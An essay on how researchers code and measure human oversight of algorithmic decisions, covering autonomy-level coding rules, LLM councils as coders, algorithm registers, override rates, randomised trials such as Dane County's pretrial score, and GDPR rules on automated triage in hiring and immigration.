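The coder applied tests in a fixed order and stopped at the first that fitted. If the developer refused all AI for the task, the answer was L1. If AI could contribute suggestions but not produce anything, the answer was L2. If the developer required approval before the AI went ahead, the answer was L3, even if the developer was otherwise enthusiastic about handing over the work. The tests for a veto and for unsupervised action came after these.

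Some answers didn't contain enough information to assign a single level. For example, a developer might say they want AI to "handle" testing without mentioning approval or a veto. Under the rules, coders gave such an answer a borderline grade of L3–L4 instead of guessing. About 8% of answers received a borderline grade of some kind. The main statistical model treated these as somewhere between the two levels, while the published distribution counted them at the lower one.

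In that distribution, 74% of answers were at L3 or below, 10% at L4 and 16% at L5. Counting the borderline answers at the higher level would raise the share above L3 from 26% to at most about 34%, so most answers would still require approval. Readers can calculate this limit only because the researchers reported how many grades were uncertain.

Two researchers independently graded the answers of 67 developers and reached a quadratically weighted kappa of 0.94. This is very high, although the weighting counts a split between L3 and L4 as only a small disagreement. The list of telltale phrases was completed using the full set of answers, so the rules may fit new answers less well. One of the two researchers had not helped to develop the rules, which is a partial safeguard. The result shows that people can apply detailed rules consistently to short texts about what developers want, but not that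 they could do the same with a long manual that never mentions approval.

### Language models as coders

The two researchers were checking grades assigned by language models. Choudhuri and colleagues gave their rules to three models from different companies, each of which graded without access to the others' grades, and kept any grade that at least two models assigned. This "council" had an agreement of 0.95 with one researcher and 0.92 with the other. Krippendorff's alpha for the council and both researchers together was 0.93.

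*TACT* (2026) describes a general version of the council method. In its final check, people code a sample without seeing the models' consensus, settle their differences, and then compare their results with the consensus. They code first because someone who has already seen a plausible grade may simply accept it.

Models do less well when the grade needs more judgement. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), three people and a language model rated how clearly users had stated their goals in 60 sequences of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 3. Weighted kappa was 0.59 to 0.70 between pairs of people, and 0.46, 0.44 and 0.74 between the model and the first, second and third person. The researchers could have concluded that the model was better than a human colleague if they had compared it only with the third person, and might have rejected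 it if they had compared it only with the second.

*Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) used a model to rate how far current technology could take over each of 18,797 work tasks in 124 economies. The scale had four levels, from 0 to 3, and tasks at levels 2 and 3 counted as exposed to automation. When a second model graded 18,169 of the classifications, it was within one level of the first for 95.0% of them, but the two models agreed on whether the task was exposed for only 75.1%.

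Agreement within one level is easy to reach on a four-level scale. A coder who rated every task 1 would be within one level of any coder who rated it 0, 1 or 2. The 75.1% figure is more informative for readers who want to know which tasks count as exposed, but it isn't corrected for chance agreement.

Garg and colleagues also warn that models may agree because they share the same errors. They therefore compared the grades with outside evidence, including human ratings of 98 tasks, which correlated with the grades at 0.75. Models that grade documents could share errors too. Three models might all take the sentence "the officer makes the final decision" as proof that the officer has real influence, and their perfect agreement would not be evidence of how the office works.

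### What the documents leave out

Coders sometimes disagree before they assign a level. Nearly a third of the FDA approvals for the 49 devices did not mention machine learning. The reviewers disagreed about whether to include a device only when they had to search elsewhere, such as on the manufacturer's website, and one found something the other had missed. Giving all coders the same documents would remove this source of disagreement, but the documents would still have gaps.

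Suppose the manual for a bank's scoring software states that the score "assists trained staff in making lending decisions". That description fits all three loan arrangements. To tell them apart, a coder needs to know whether the bank has set a cut-off below which the software refuses applicants. The vendor may not know, because the bank chooses the cut-off after buying the software.

Default settings are also easy to miss. Coders may read in the manual that officers can approve or refuse, but not that the screen opens with "refuse" already selected. Coders also can't tell how long a review takes from a procedure that only requires an officer to review every file. An officer with sixty files in a four-hour afternoon has four minutes for each, including the time to open the payslips and write to the applicant.

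Documents often describe the right to override the software but not how often people use it. Two banks could have the same override policy, but officers might override 2% of recommendations at one and 30% at the other. These rates wouldn't prove how much the software influenced the officers, but a coder who has only the policy can't distinguish the two banks.

### What public registers record

Government registers of algorithms could fill some of these gaps, because officials write the entries about systems in use. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) lists Britain and the Netherlands among the countries with registers, and dates Canada's announcement of its first federal AI register to November 2025. US federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. The four countries differ considerably in how much detail they record about the human role.

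| Register | What officials enter about the human role | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | How the tool fits into the decision, what it shows the decision maker, what people decide and review, their training, and how to appeal | Free text |
| Netherlands, Algorithm Register | How people check and adjust the results | Free text |
| Canada, first version of the federal AI register | Who uses the system and what it does, with no separate field for human review | Mostly general description |
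| United States, 2024 federal inventory | For uses that affect rights or safety, whether the AI can carry out a decision or action without direct human involvement | Fixed choices |

The British form gives a coder the most information. It has a field for how often staff use the tool, which can help a coder estimate the time per case. If an entry reports 12,000 cases a month and the department has ten reviewers, each handles about 60 cases per working day, or one every eight minutes. But departments answer in their own words, so one may write a page where another writes only "a human is always in the loop".

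The American question is easier to code because the answers are fixed. However, a "no" covers both an official who investigates every case and one who approves a hundred at a time. Canada has a more detailed source outside its register, the impact assessment that federal departments complete for automated decision systems. It includes yes-or-no questions on whether the system will only assist a decision maker, whether people can override it, and whether the department will log the overrides. The answers still describe what the department has planned, so they don't show whether it kept the log.

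As *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* notes, earlier research found that transparency alone doesn't guarantee meaningful oversight and can create unwarranted trust. A completed "human review" field may create such trust if nobody checks the answer.

### When organisations grade themselves

The organisation that fills in a register knows far more about its system than an outside coder does, but it may also benefit from a particular answer. Under New York City's hiring law, for example, employers first decide for themselves whether their software is covered. If it is, they must publish the results of a bias audit and notify candidates.

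Researchers from Cornell University, Data & Society and Consumer Reports organised a check of 391 employers after enforcement began in 2023. They found published audits from 18 employers (fewer than 5%) and the required notices from 13. They couldn't conclude that employers without a published audit had broken the law. Such an employer might use no such software, might have decided that its software was exempt, or might be ignoring its duties. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, a situation the researchers called "null compliance".

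The New York State Comptroller later audited the city department that enforces the law and published the results in December 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. These were not legal findings, so some of the companies may have had a good explanation. But a few borderline judgements can't explain a gap this large, and it shows that results can depend heavily on who does the checking and how thoroughly.

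The department relied mainly on complaints and received only two in the two years the audit covered. Job applicants are unlikely to be able to complain about software if the employer has decided it doesn't have to tell them about it.

An employer that calls its software exempt saves the cost of an audit and avoids publishing results that might embarrass it. It can reach that conclusion honestly, because the definition leaves room for interpretation. In New York, an employer that decides it is exempt leaves no record of its reasoning for a second coder to read. The EU AI Act requires providers to document and register their exemptions, so an authority can at least find and examine the claim.

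### Replacing the level with yes-or-no questions

A level combines several facts, so two coders can agree on all of them and still choose different levels. Suppose someone carefully plans an analysis with little help from AI, then lets an AI agent write all the code. To choose a single level, each coder has to decide how much the planning and the programming each count.

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) observed 20 professionals using an AI agent for a data analysis task. Experts more often broke the problem down and steered the agent, while novices more often left substantive decisions to it. A coder can record each of these behaviours separately, without weighing them against each other to choose a level.

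Yes-or-no questions take this further by covering one fact at a time. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (2026) proposes a preliminary checklist of this kind. For each component of a system, the assessor answers questions such as whether it can carry out a clinical action independently and whether a clinician must approve the action first. The answers determine the level, generally the highest that fits. Recording them alongside the level would let readers see why it was assigned.

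For the three loan arrangements, a coder with the bank's written procedures might fill in a table like this one.

| Question | Advisory | Confirmation | Cut-off, below the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the software produce an outcome, not only a score? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can the outcome take effect before a person approves it? | No | No | Yes |
| Must the officer give a written reason for departing from the software's output? | No | Yes | Not applicable |
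| Do the documents give the usual time per case? | No | No | Not applicable |
| Do the documents give the override rate? | No | No | Not applicable |

Two coders might argue over whether the advisory arrangement is at level 3 or 4 of the ten-level list, but they would have little reason to disagree about these answers. The last two rows also let them agree on what information is missing. If they had to assign a single level, one coder might assume that the officers review files carefully and another that they don't, and the grade would show neither assumption. Anyone who later wants a level can work it out from the answers using a published rule, and can change the rule without reading the documents again.

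The wording of the question matters more than the number of possible answers. Coders sorted the 100 systems at the start of this section into only two categories, yet kappa was 0.31. If the question is "Does the system decide?", each coder has to work out what deciding means. "Can the refusal letter go out before anyone approves it?" is easier to interpret because it describes a specific event, which a procedure may well mention. The models in Garg and colleagues' study gave yes-or-no answers but still disagreed about a quarter of the tasks, because they had to judge whether technology could take over a "nontrivial share" of the work.

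Merging categories may by itself improve agreement only modestly. *Beyond Feeling Better* (2026) compared four sets of labels that AI coders had given to 40 turns of emotional support conversations. Average kappa was 0.63 with ten detailed codes and 0.72 after the researchers merged them into three groups. *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* kept five categories and reached a kappa of 0.94. Two coders sorted 1,482 device listings by function and disagreed on only 55. They had written rules for likely points of confusion. For example, software whose main output is an alert belonged under decision support, even if it worked by reading an image. But these categories describe what a device does, which coders can usually find in the manufacturer's description, and not how much a doctor contributes.

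On any question, coders can agree with each other and still miss a rare answer. If only 5 systems in 100 can send a refusal without approval, two coders who always answered "no" would agree on all 100 and be right about 95, but miss the other five. A pilot test should therefore include extra systems for which the answer is probably "yes", and report agreement on those separately.

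## What can observing decisions show that documents cannot?

An observer who reads a system's logs or sits beside loan officers can fill many of the gaps that a bank's documents leave. But Meyer (2024) points out in *Doing AI* that few studies examine how decision-support software is actually used, despite the huge literature on it. One review that Meyer cites found that medical staff used such tools in only 34.2% of the events where they could have. The hospitals' documents would have shown a coder that the tools were available, but not how often staff used them.

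### What an observer can record

The override rate is the share of recommendations that people depart from. If an officer receives 200 recommendations and decides differently in 10 cases, the rate is 5%. The calculation should leave out cases in which the officer had no choice, and it should show which way the overrides went, because turning refusals into approvals means something different from the reverse. How often people look at the recommendations also matters. If doctors open the advice in only 34.2% of events and follow 90% of what they open, the override rate is 10%, but they have followed the software in only about 31% of events.

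Time per case can show that a careful review was impossible. Meyer estimates that a person needs several minutes to consider a credit application carefully. If a bank's log shows that officers typically confirm a refusal 20 seconds after opening the file, they can't have read the payslips and bank statements. A long time is weaker evidence that a careful review took place, because the officer may have left the file open during lunch. A log of which documents the officer opened helps to distinguish a review from an idle file.

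Recorded reasons can show how much weight people gave the software's output. But in the confirmation arrangement, officers write reasons only when they override, so the bank has no record of why they agreed. Court rulings are a better source because judges have to explain their decisions either way. *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025) reports on a search that found 104 Spanish appeal rulings discussing VioGén, the system most Spanish police forces use to estimate whether a woman who has reported violence by her partner will be attacked again. The court in Cádiz imposed restraining orders even when the police score was the only evidence so far and the risk was low. In one Madrid case, the judges refused protection despite a score of "extreme" because nothing else pointed to a risk and the couple's accounts conflicted. The same score could therefore be enough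 to decide a case in one court but not in another. But 104 rulings are very few compared with the 37,270 protection orders people applied for in 2021 alone.

Shadowing staff through their working day can fill gaps in the logs. A researcher can see whether a loan officer forms a view before looking at the score, or asks a colleague what to do when the two conflict. Interviews are cheaper but depend on what people notice about themselves. Martínez Garay's team interviewed nine of the 16 specialist judges for violence against women in the Valencia region. The judges said that they took the VioGén score into account but never treated it as decisive, and most left it to court staff to look up. They may be right, but a judge could give the same answer without realising how much the score had affected them.

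### The weight of advice

Experimenters can measure a change of mind directly by asking for a judgement before and after a person sees advice. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final judgement − initial judgement) / (advice − initial judgement)

Suppose an officer first puts an applicant's risk of default at 10%, sees a software estimate of 20%, and settles on 14%. The weight of advice is (14 − 10) / (20 − 10), or 0.4, so the officer moved 40% of the way towards the software's estimate. A weight of 0 means the officer ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. The weight is negative if the officer moved away from the advice, and above 1 if they overshot it. If the advice matches the initial judgement, the formula divides by zero, so the case has to be left out.

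An average weight can mislead, because a weight of 0.5 could come from a group in which everyone compromised or from one in which half the officers copied the software and half ignored it. The weight also measures a shift in judgement, which may not change the outcome. Suppose a bank lends only when the officer judges the risk to be below 10%. One officer moves from 14% to 11% after seeing an estimate of 4%, a weight of 0.3, and still refuses the loan. Another moves from 11% to 9% after seeing an estimate of 1%, a weight of only 0.2, and approves the loan as a result.

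Asking for an initial judgement may also change how people use the advice. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites experiments in which people worked better with an algorithm if they had to make a preliminary decision. A weight measured this way may therefore be wrong for an office where officers see the score from the start. Officers might change their minds after a second look at the file, even without advice, so a careful experiment includes a group that reconsiders each case but never sees the software's estimate.

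### Why agreement is not influence

A researcher can measure a tool's actual influence by having it make a recommendation in every case, showing people the recommendation in only some cases, and comparing how often their decisions match it with and without seeing it.

Here are the results for two imaginary tools, each of which recommends either approval or refusal.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
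| Decisions that match when people see the recommendation | 95% | 70% |
| Decisions that match when it is hidden | 90% | 40% |
| Override rate | 5% | 30% |
| Net shift towards the recommendation | 5 points | 30 points |

People override tool B six times as often as tool A, yet tool B has more influence, because most of tool A's recommendations are what people would have decided anyway. An inspector who had only the override rates would probably worry about tool A instead of tool B.

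The net shift is the smallest share of decisions a tool could have changed, because some people may react against a recommendation. Tool A might have moved 7% of decisions towards its advice and 2% away from it, for a net shift of 5 points and a total change of 9%. Without tool A, 10% of decisions differed from its advice, so at most 10% could have moved towards it. With the tool, 5% differed, so at most 5% could have moved away. Tool A therefore changed between 5% and 15% of decisions. The same reasoning gives 30% to 90% for tool B, so tool B changed more decisions even if the true figures are 15% for A and 30% for B.

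All this assumes that the two groups of cases are alike. If managers hide the recommendation only in difficult cases, agreement will be lower in that group regardless of the tool's influence on decisions. Assigning cases at random avoids this problem.

The method also works for language models, which often produce a summary or a draft rather than a score. A shop could give its clerk an AI agent's summary for half of the refund claims, chosen at random, and only the original records for the other half. A difference in refund rates would show that the summaries had an effect. Equal rates would not rule one out, because the summaries might lead to extra refunds in some claims and extra refusals in others. Anthropic's 2026 figures on how often people approve or interrupt its programming agent include no such comparison, so they don't show what the same people would have done without its suggestions.

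### A pretrial score in Dane County

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, made this comparison in court. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the first real-world randomised trial of how an algorithmic risk score affects judges' decisions. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signature bond (a promise to return to court) or require cash bail (a deposit). The Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and nine facts about their criminal history to estimate the risks that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A fixed formula then combines these risk scores with other considerations to recommend one of the two options.

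Staff calculated the score for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, and prosecutors could not manipulate them. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes the defence lawyer described the defendant's job and family. Case assignment ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and the published analysis covers 1,891 cases from the first year.

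Imai and colleagues found little overall effect on the judge's decisions. The judge gave signature bonds to 705 people in the cases with a score and to 705 in the cases without one. But in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues compared each decision with the recommendation, and their counts show that the judge did respond to it.

| The software recommended | Judge required cash, score hidden | Judge required cash, score shown |
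|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25.2%) | 243 of 948 (25.6%) |

The judge required cash less often when the software recommended a signature bond and more often when it recommended cash, so the overall rate of cash requirements barely changed. Agreement with the recommendation rose from 69.9% to 75.5%. This increase of 5.6 points has a standard error of 2.0, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The score had about as much influence as tool A, although the judge overrode it about as often as people overrode tool B.

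An algorithm can influence a judge's decisions without improving them. To find out whether the decisions got better, researchers need to know who would have committed a crime if released on a signature bond, and they can't observe this for people who had to pay cash. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Random assignment partly solves it. A decision is wrong if the judge gives a signature bond to someone who then offends, or requires cash from someone who would not have offended. Researchers can count the first kind of error. The number of errors of the second kind equals the number of people who would not have offended minus the number who got a signature bond and did not offend. That first number is unknown, but as a share of each randomly assigned group it should be about the same, so it cancels out when researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's.

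With this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in accuracy from showing the score. For new crimes, the error rate in the published counts was about 1.7 percentage points lower with the score than without it, a difference that could easily be chance. They also estimated that the software alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it would have required cash bail from more people who were not going to offend. A large language model in the judge's place also did worse, but that result is from 2024 and is a poor guide to current models.

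### Child-welfare screeners shown faulty scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault created a test that no agency could have run deliberately. Call workers there decide whether to investigate reports that a child may be neglected or abused. Since August 2016, they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records about the family. The software marks some of the highest-risk cases "mandatory screen-in", but a worker may decline to investigate one if a supervisor agrees.

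For a time, a fault caused the software to miscalculate some of the scores, often because it recorded a zero where the family had a relevant history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. They studied 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, leaving out those the workers were legally required to investigate.

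As in Dane County, the change was not visible in the overall rate. Workers investigated about 45% of calls both before and after the tool arrived, probably because staffing limited the number of investigations. But they investigated 71% of the cases that a correct score would have marked as mandatory, up from 58% before the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues know of no change in policy or in the type of calls that would explain the rise, but they can't rule one out because they compared two periods rather than randomly chosen groups.

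Workers investigated only 66% of the cases labelled "mandatory", and only 57% when the label was a mistake. The clearest results are for scores that were too low. Among cases that displayed a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. The social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second. The call workers had therefore noticed something real that the displayed score did not reflect. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

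The workers compensated for much of the fault even though it was silent, unlike many of the breakdowns in laboratory experiments on automation. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons. The workers had heard the call and could look up the correct records themselves. They had also learned the job before the score existed, so newer staff might not do as well. The software displayed only a number. An explanation might have exposed the fault, but it might also have persuaded workers that they didn't need to check the records. The study can't show which of these factors mattered. Many of the errors were also small.

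### Staff who rarely change the score

Spanish police seem to be a clear example of people deferring to software. Officers fill in a form about the violence, the suspect and the victim, and the VioGén software converts the answers into a risk level. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) gives the best-known statistic, that officers leave the level unchanged 95% of the time, and concludes that they are delegating their judgement to the system. The figure comes from a 2014 source, but officials still put it at about 95% a decade later, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024).

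The 95% is weaker evidence than it looks. Officers may raise the level but not lower it, so an officer who thinks it is too high cannot record that disagreement. Officers also influence the level before it appears. Two policewomen told Martínez Garay's team that almost every item on the form requires a judgement, such as whether a man's jealousy is exaggerated. An officer who is worried about a woman may answer in a way that produces a high level and then have no reason to change it. Nobody has hidden the level from a random group of officers, so we don't know how often officers would choose the same level on their own.

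The police rules are better evidence of how much the software matters. The risk level automatically determines a package of protection, from safety advice to permanent guard. Officers can add a personal safety plan but can't remove anything from the package. So even if every officer would have chosen the same risk level, nobody at the station decides what protection follows from it.

Polish job counsellors changed the software's result even less often. From 2014, job centres used a computer-based interview, since abolished by the government, to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could receive. Counsellors could change the profile, but the digital rights group Panoptykon reported in 2015 that they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. That rate is consistent with deference, and counsellors with long queues had little time to do more than accept the result.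 But as with the Spanish figure, nobody measured which profiles the counsellors would have chosen on their own.

The Spanish figure may also be out of date. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) introduced a new protocol for assessing risk. The official statistics for May 2026, *Datos estadísticos* (2026), list four risk levels, each with compulsory protection measures, instead of the earlier five. Officers may respond differently to the new levels.

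### Can reviewers do what the policies assume?

Many governments let agencies use an algorithm only if a person oversees it. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that take this approach. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasise that staff keep their discretion, and 7 require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that they all assume, without good evidence, that people can recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes.

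Much of the research Green cites suggests that people often can't oversee algorithms effectively. They overlook problems that a system doesn't flag, and follow its advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Training reduces these errors but does not eliminate them. Explanations can increase people's trust in recommendations that are wrong. In London, police officers judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several American jurisdictions do override risk scores, but frequently to detain people the tool recommended releasing.

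Green's explanation is that agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. A loan officer who can't estimate the risk of default as well as the software will also struggle to tell which of its estimates are wrong. This fits a fairly consistent finding, reported by Meyer, that a person using a decision aid does no better than the person or the aid alone, whichever is better.

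Green argues that ineffective oversight may also do harm, because it makes a poor algorithm seem safe and shifts the blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although the department's leaders had chosen to use the technology. Green also criticises a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score, but a score can only improve sentences if it changes some of them.

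The Allegheny study is the main counter-example, and Green acknowledges it. Ben-Michael and colleagues later published another from Dane County, where the judge went against about a quarter of the recommendations and still made fewer errors than the software would have made alone. In both places, people had information that the software lacked, such as the caller's account or the details of the arrest. Reviewers in the London study were judging whether two faces matched, and had much less information to add.

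Overrides are also harder to call mistakes than some of this research implies. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that call workers have to consider more than risk. A worker may accept that a family is high-risk and still decide not to investigate because a colleague visited last week. A study that counts every departure from an accurate prediction as an error would count that decision as an error.

Green is therefore right that a policy shouldn't assume human oversight works, but the evidence doesn't show that people are generally incapable of effective oversight. Green would require an agency to publish evidence that its form of oversight works and to obtain public approval before using the algorithm. The agency could gather this evidence by running a trial like Dane County's or by giving staff test cases that contain known errors. It would still need public approval, because a trial can't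 settle whether a community wants the police to use facial recognition at all.

### What observers miss

Observers need access, and the organisation that runs the software can refuse it. Eticas asked Spain's Interior Ministry for information about VioGén in 2018 and got a meeting only after a member of parliament helped. It later offered to audit the system confidentially and free of charge, but the ministry never accepted. Martínez Garay's team did receive data, but the first set contained nothing about repeat violence, and in one file more than 70% of nationality entries were uncoded. Organisations that expect a good result are probably more willing to grant access, so the published studies may give too favourable a picture. Allegheny County was unusual in being open about a fault in its own software.

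People may work differently when they know someone is watching. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on automation when they had to answer for their decisions. A researcher sitting beside a loan officer could have the same effect, reducing the deference the researcher came to measure. Logs avoid this problem if officers are used to them, but not if managers start using override rates to judge performance. For example, an officer who needs a 5% override rate can reach it by overriding a few low-stakes cases.

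Experiments can change behaviour too. A judge who sees scores in every second case may learn which facts produce a high score and start to weigh them in the cases without scores. This would make the two groups of decisions more alike, so the trial would underestimate the score's influence. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate how judges might respond to different ways of assigning cases, and how this would change the measured effect. A simulation can show that the design of a trial matters, but not how the judge in Dane County responded.

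Some cases are easier to observe than others, and they may not be typical. In Spain, a judge can ask a forensic doctor to reassess a woman's risk. In 117 reassessments between March 2021 and March 2022, the doctor's risk level matched the police level in 45.3% of cases, was higher in 34.2% and lower in 20.5%. That is far below the officers' 95% agreement, but judges mostly request a reassessment when a case is doubtful or the risk is high. The doctors also interview the suspect, which the police usually can't do. The Star reports on another selected group, 98 killings that a judicial body reviewed. VioGén had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. Those are terrible failures, but nobody can calculate how often low ratings are wrong from files that cover only killings. According to the ministry, about 14% of all women rated low-risk reported being harmed again.

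High ratings are hard to check for the opposite reason. If police protect a woman and nobody attacks her, the rating may have been too high or the protection may have worked. One Spanish study that Martínez Garay describes tried to separate these explanations using 194 cases in which the police had found some risk but provided no protection. The rate of repeat violence was 38.7% in this group and 13.6% among women who had protection. The difference suggests that protection works, but it may overstate the effect because police had reopened the unprotected cases after a new complaint.

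Software can also change which cases reach a person. In the cut-off arrangement, suppose 1,000 people apply, the software refuses 600, and an officer overrides its advice on 8 of the remaining 400. The officer's override rate is 2%, but it leaves out the 600 people whose files the officer never saw. Rates can also change over time because the mix of cases changes. Suppose officers agree with the software in 98% of clear cases and 60% of borderline ones. If half of the applications are borderline, overall agreement is 79%. If the bank then uses the same score to choose whom to send its advertisements, and borderline cases fall to a tenth of applications, agreement rises to about 94%. An observer comparing the two years might conclude that the officers had become more deferential, although they treated each kind of application exactly as before.

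## Where does shaping a decision become deciding it?

An officer's override rate leaves out everyone whose file the software never sent to the officer. Hiring raises the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a company. Software scores the applications and sends the top 50 to a manager, who reads them carefully and hires five.

### Fifty applications out of a thousand

The manager picked all five new employees and could have picked any of the other 45 finalists, so the final step makes this a human decision with some help from software. But of the 995 people who didn't get a job, the manager turned down 45 and the software turned down 950, whose applications nobody read.

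Both descriptions are accurate, but they are useful for different questions. The final step is the right place to look if the company wants to know why it hired one finalist rather than another, because only the manager can explain that choice. A rejected applicant who asks whether anyone considered their application needs the count by applicant, because the manager's reading of the 50, however careful, doesn't cover the other 950.

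Neither description shows how much difference the software made. Suppose that if the manager had read all 1,000 applications, four of the five hires would have been the same and the fifth would have been someone the software rejected. The software then changed the outcome for two people, one who lost a job and one who gained it. We could therefore measure its contribution as none of the five final choices, 950 of the 1,000 first-round results, or two changed outcomes.

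The last figure also depends on what the manager would have done without the software. Reading 1,000 applications at five minutes each would take more than 83 hours, so the manager might instead have picked 50 at random. Those 50 would include, on average, only 0.25 of the five people the company hired, so compared with random selection, the software changed nearly every hire.

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) spoke to more than 30 employers and found that automation was most common in the early filtering of candidates, according to National Technology News' *ICO warns businesses over use of automated hiring tools*. Most of the employers told the regulator that their tools only supported decisions. But Technology's Legal Edge's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026) explains that the evidence showed many tools making decisions without meaningful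 human involvement. Some employers may have been describing the final interview when the regulator was asking about the early filtering.

For British employers, the regulator's guidance largely settles which stage counts as a decision. ICO's *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection* includes shortlisting and rejecting a candidate among the decisions that the law on automation can cover. The 950 rejections are therefore decisions, not just preparation for the manager's choice. The law firm Wiggin adds that the regulator expects employers to involve humans consistently for all candidates within a hiring stage, so having a person read only a few of the 950 rejected applications would not be enough.

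Another law firm, Ropes & Gray, gives an example in which software cuts 500 CVs to ten and a manager glances at the list before inviting all ten to interview. The firm thinks this is likely to be automated decision-making because the manager only glanced at the list. That is a good reason to doubt that the manager helped choose the ten, but even a manager who studied the shortlist for a day would have had no part in rejecting the other 490.

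### Decisions made in several stages

Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, examined how Article 22 of the GDPR applies to processes in which software handles some of the stages. As Palmiotto (2024) explains in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, they distinguish decision support from triage. An employer uses a score as decision support if someone reads every application and treats the score as one piece of information among others. In triage, software sorts cases into categories that determine what happens to each case next, which is how the score is used in the hiring example.

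Binns and Veale identify five complications, all of which arise in the hiring example. A process can have plenty of human input overall and still leave some people without any, as happens to the 950 applicants in that example. It is also unclear whether the decision is the score, the cut to 50 or the manager's choice of five.

Article 22's condition about significant effects may cover the effects a step could have, or only those it did have. The sift could have ended anyone's application, so if potential effects count, all 1,000 applicants were subject to a significant automated decision. If only actual effects count, the 50 who went through may not have been.

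Software can also rule out an outcome before a person gets involved. The manager can't hire the applicant who came 51st, however good the application was. Finally, a lawyer who looks only at the last step may overlook the importance of the earlier ones. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, thinks this may be the most significant of the five problems, because earlier automation determines which options are left for the person making the final decision. Hildebrandt gives the example of software estimating how much someone would be willing to pay. The estimate can inform human decisions about insurance, housing or credit, and Article 22 doesn't apply because a person makes the final decision.

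Binns and Veale concluded that courts and regulators would struggle to reach clear, fair and consistent interpretations in many realistic cases. Davis and Schwemer (2023), in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, proposed addressing part of the problem by treating more of the early steps as decisions. They start from the legal scholar Lee Bygrave's remark that deciding about a person ordinarily means adopting "a particular attitude, opinion or stance" towards them. They would count recommendations and other measures that lead to a particular result as decisions, so that an organisation could not avoid the rule by adding a token reviewer at the end.

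They also raise the objection that if every automated recommendation is itself a decision, the word "solely" in Article 22 no longer excludes anything. This objection is strong for a score that a manager reads next to the full application, because the law seems to have left such cases out on purpose. It is much weaker for the 950, because no person took any later step in their cases and only the software contributed.

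### Flags that decide who gets investigated

From 2015 to 2020, the British Home Office used a "visa streaming" tool that sorted applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. Officials scrutinised higher-risk applicants more closely. When two campaigning organisations challenged the tool, the Home Office replied that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". Palmiotto reports that applicants of certain nationalities were more likely to be refused and waited longer for an answer.

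Software that influences which files officials check can change who is refused, even if the officials never make a mistake. Suppose two groups of 1,000 applicants each include 50 people whose papers have a flaw that justifies refusal. Officials check 80% of the files in the group that the software rates high-risk and find 40 of the flaws. They check 20% of the files in the other group and find ten. The refusal rates are 4% and 1%, although both groups had the same number of flawed applications and every refusal was justified. An auditor who reviewed only the refusals would find nothing wrong, and the difference in rates might even look like proof that the software had rated the groups correctly.

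An investigation can also be a burden whatever its result. Since 2019, the Home Office has used software to give couples who plan to marry a red or green rating, depending on the risk that the marriage is a sham. A red rating could lead to interviews, home visits and a delay of up to 70 days. Palmiotto calls this "automated suspicion" to distinguish it from software that only assigns files to caseworkers. According to Legal Action Group's *Automated decision making risks to fairness*, since at least the end of 2021 officials have had to review every red case by hand before deciding whether to investigate. A person therefore makes that decision and can correct a mistaken red rating, but the review cannot correct mistaken green ratings.

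Some systems automate only favourable decisions. Under the rules for ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation system for visitors who don't need a visa, software issues the authorisation if its checks find nothing, and an official examines the application if they find something. The hiring software automates only rejections. Even if both systems settled 95% of cases without a person, a person would consider everyone ETIAS turned down but hardly anyone the company turned down. A percentage of automated decisions is therefore hard to interpret without separate figures for favourable and unfavourable outcomes.

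### Gates and switches

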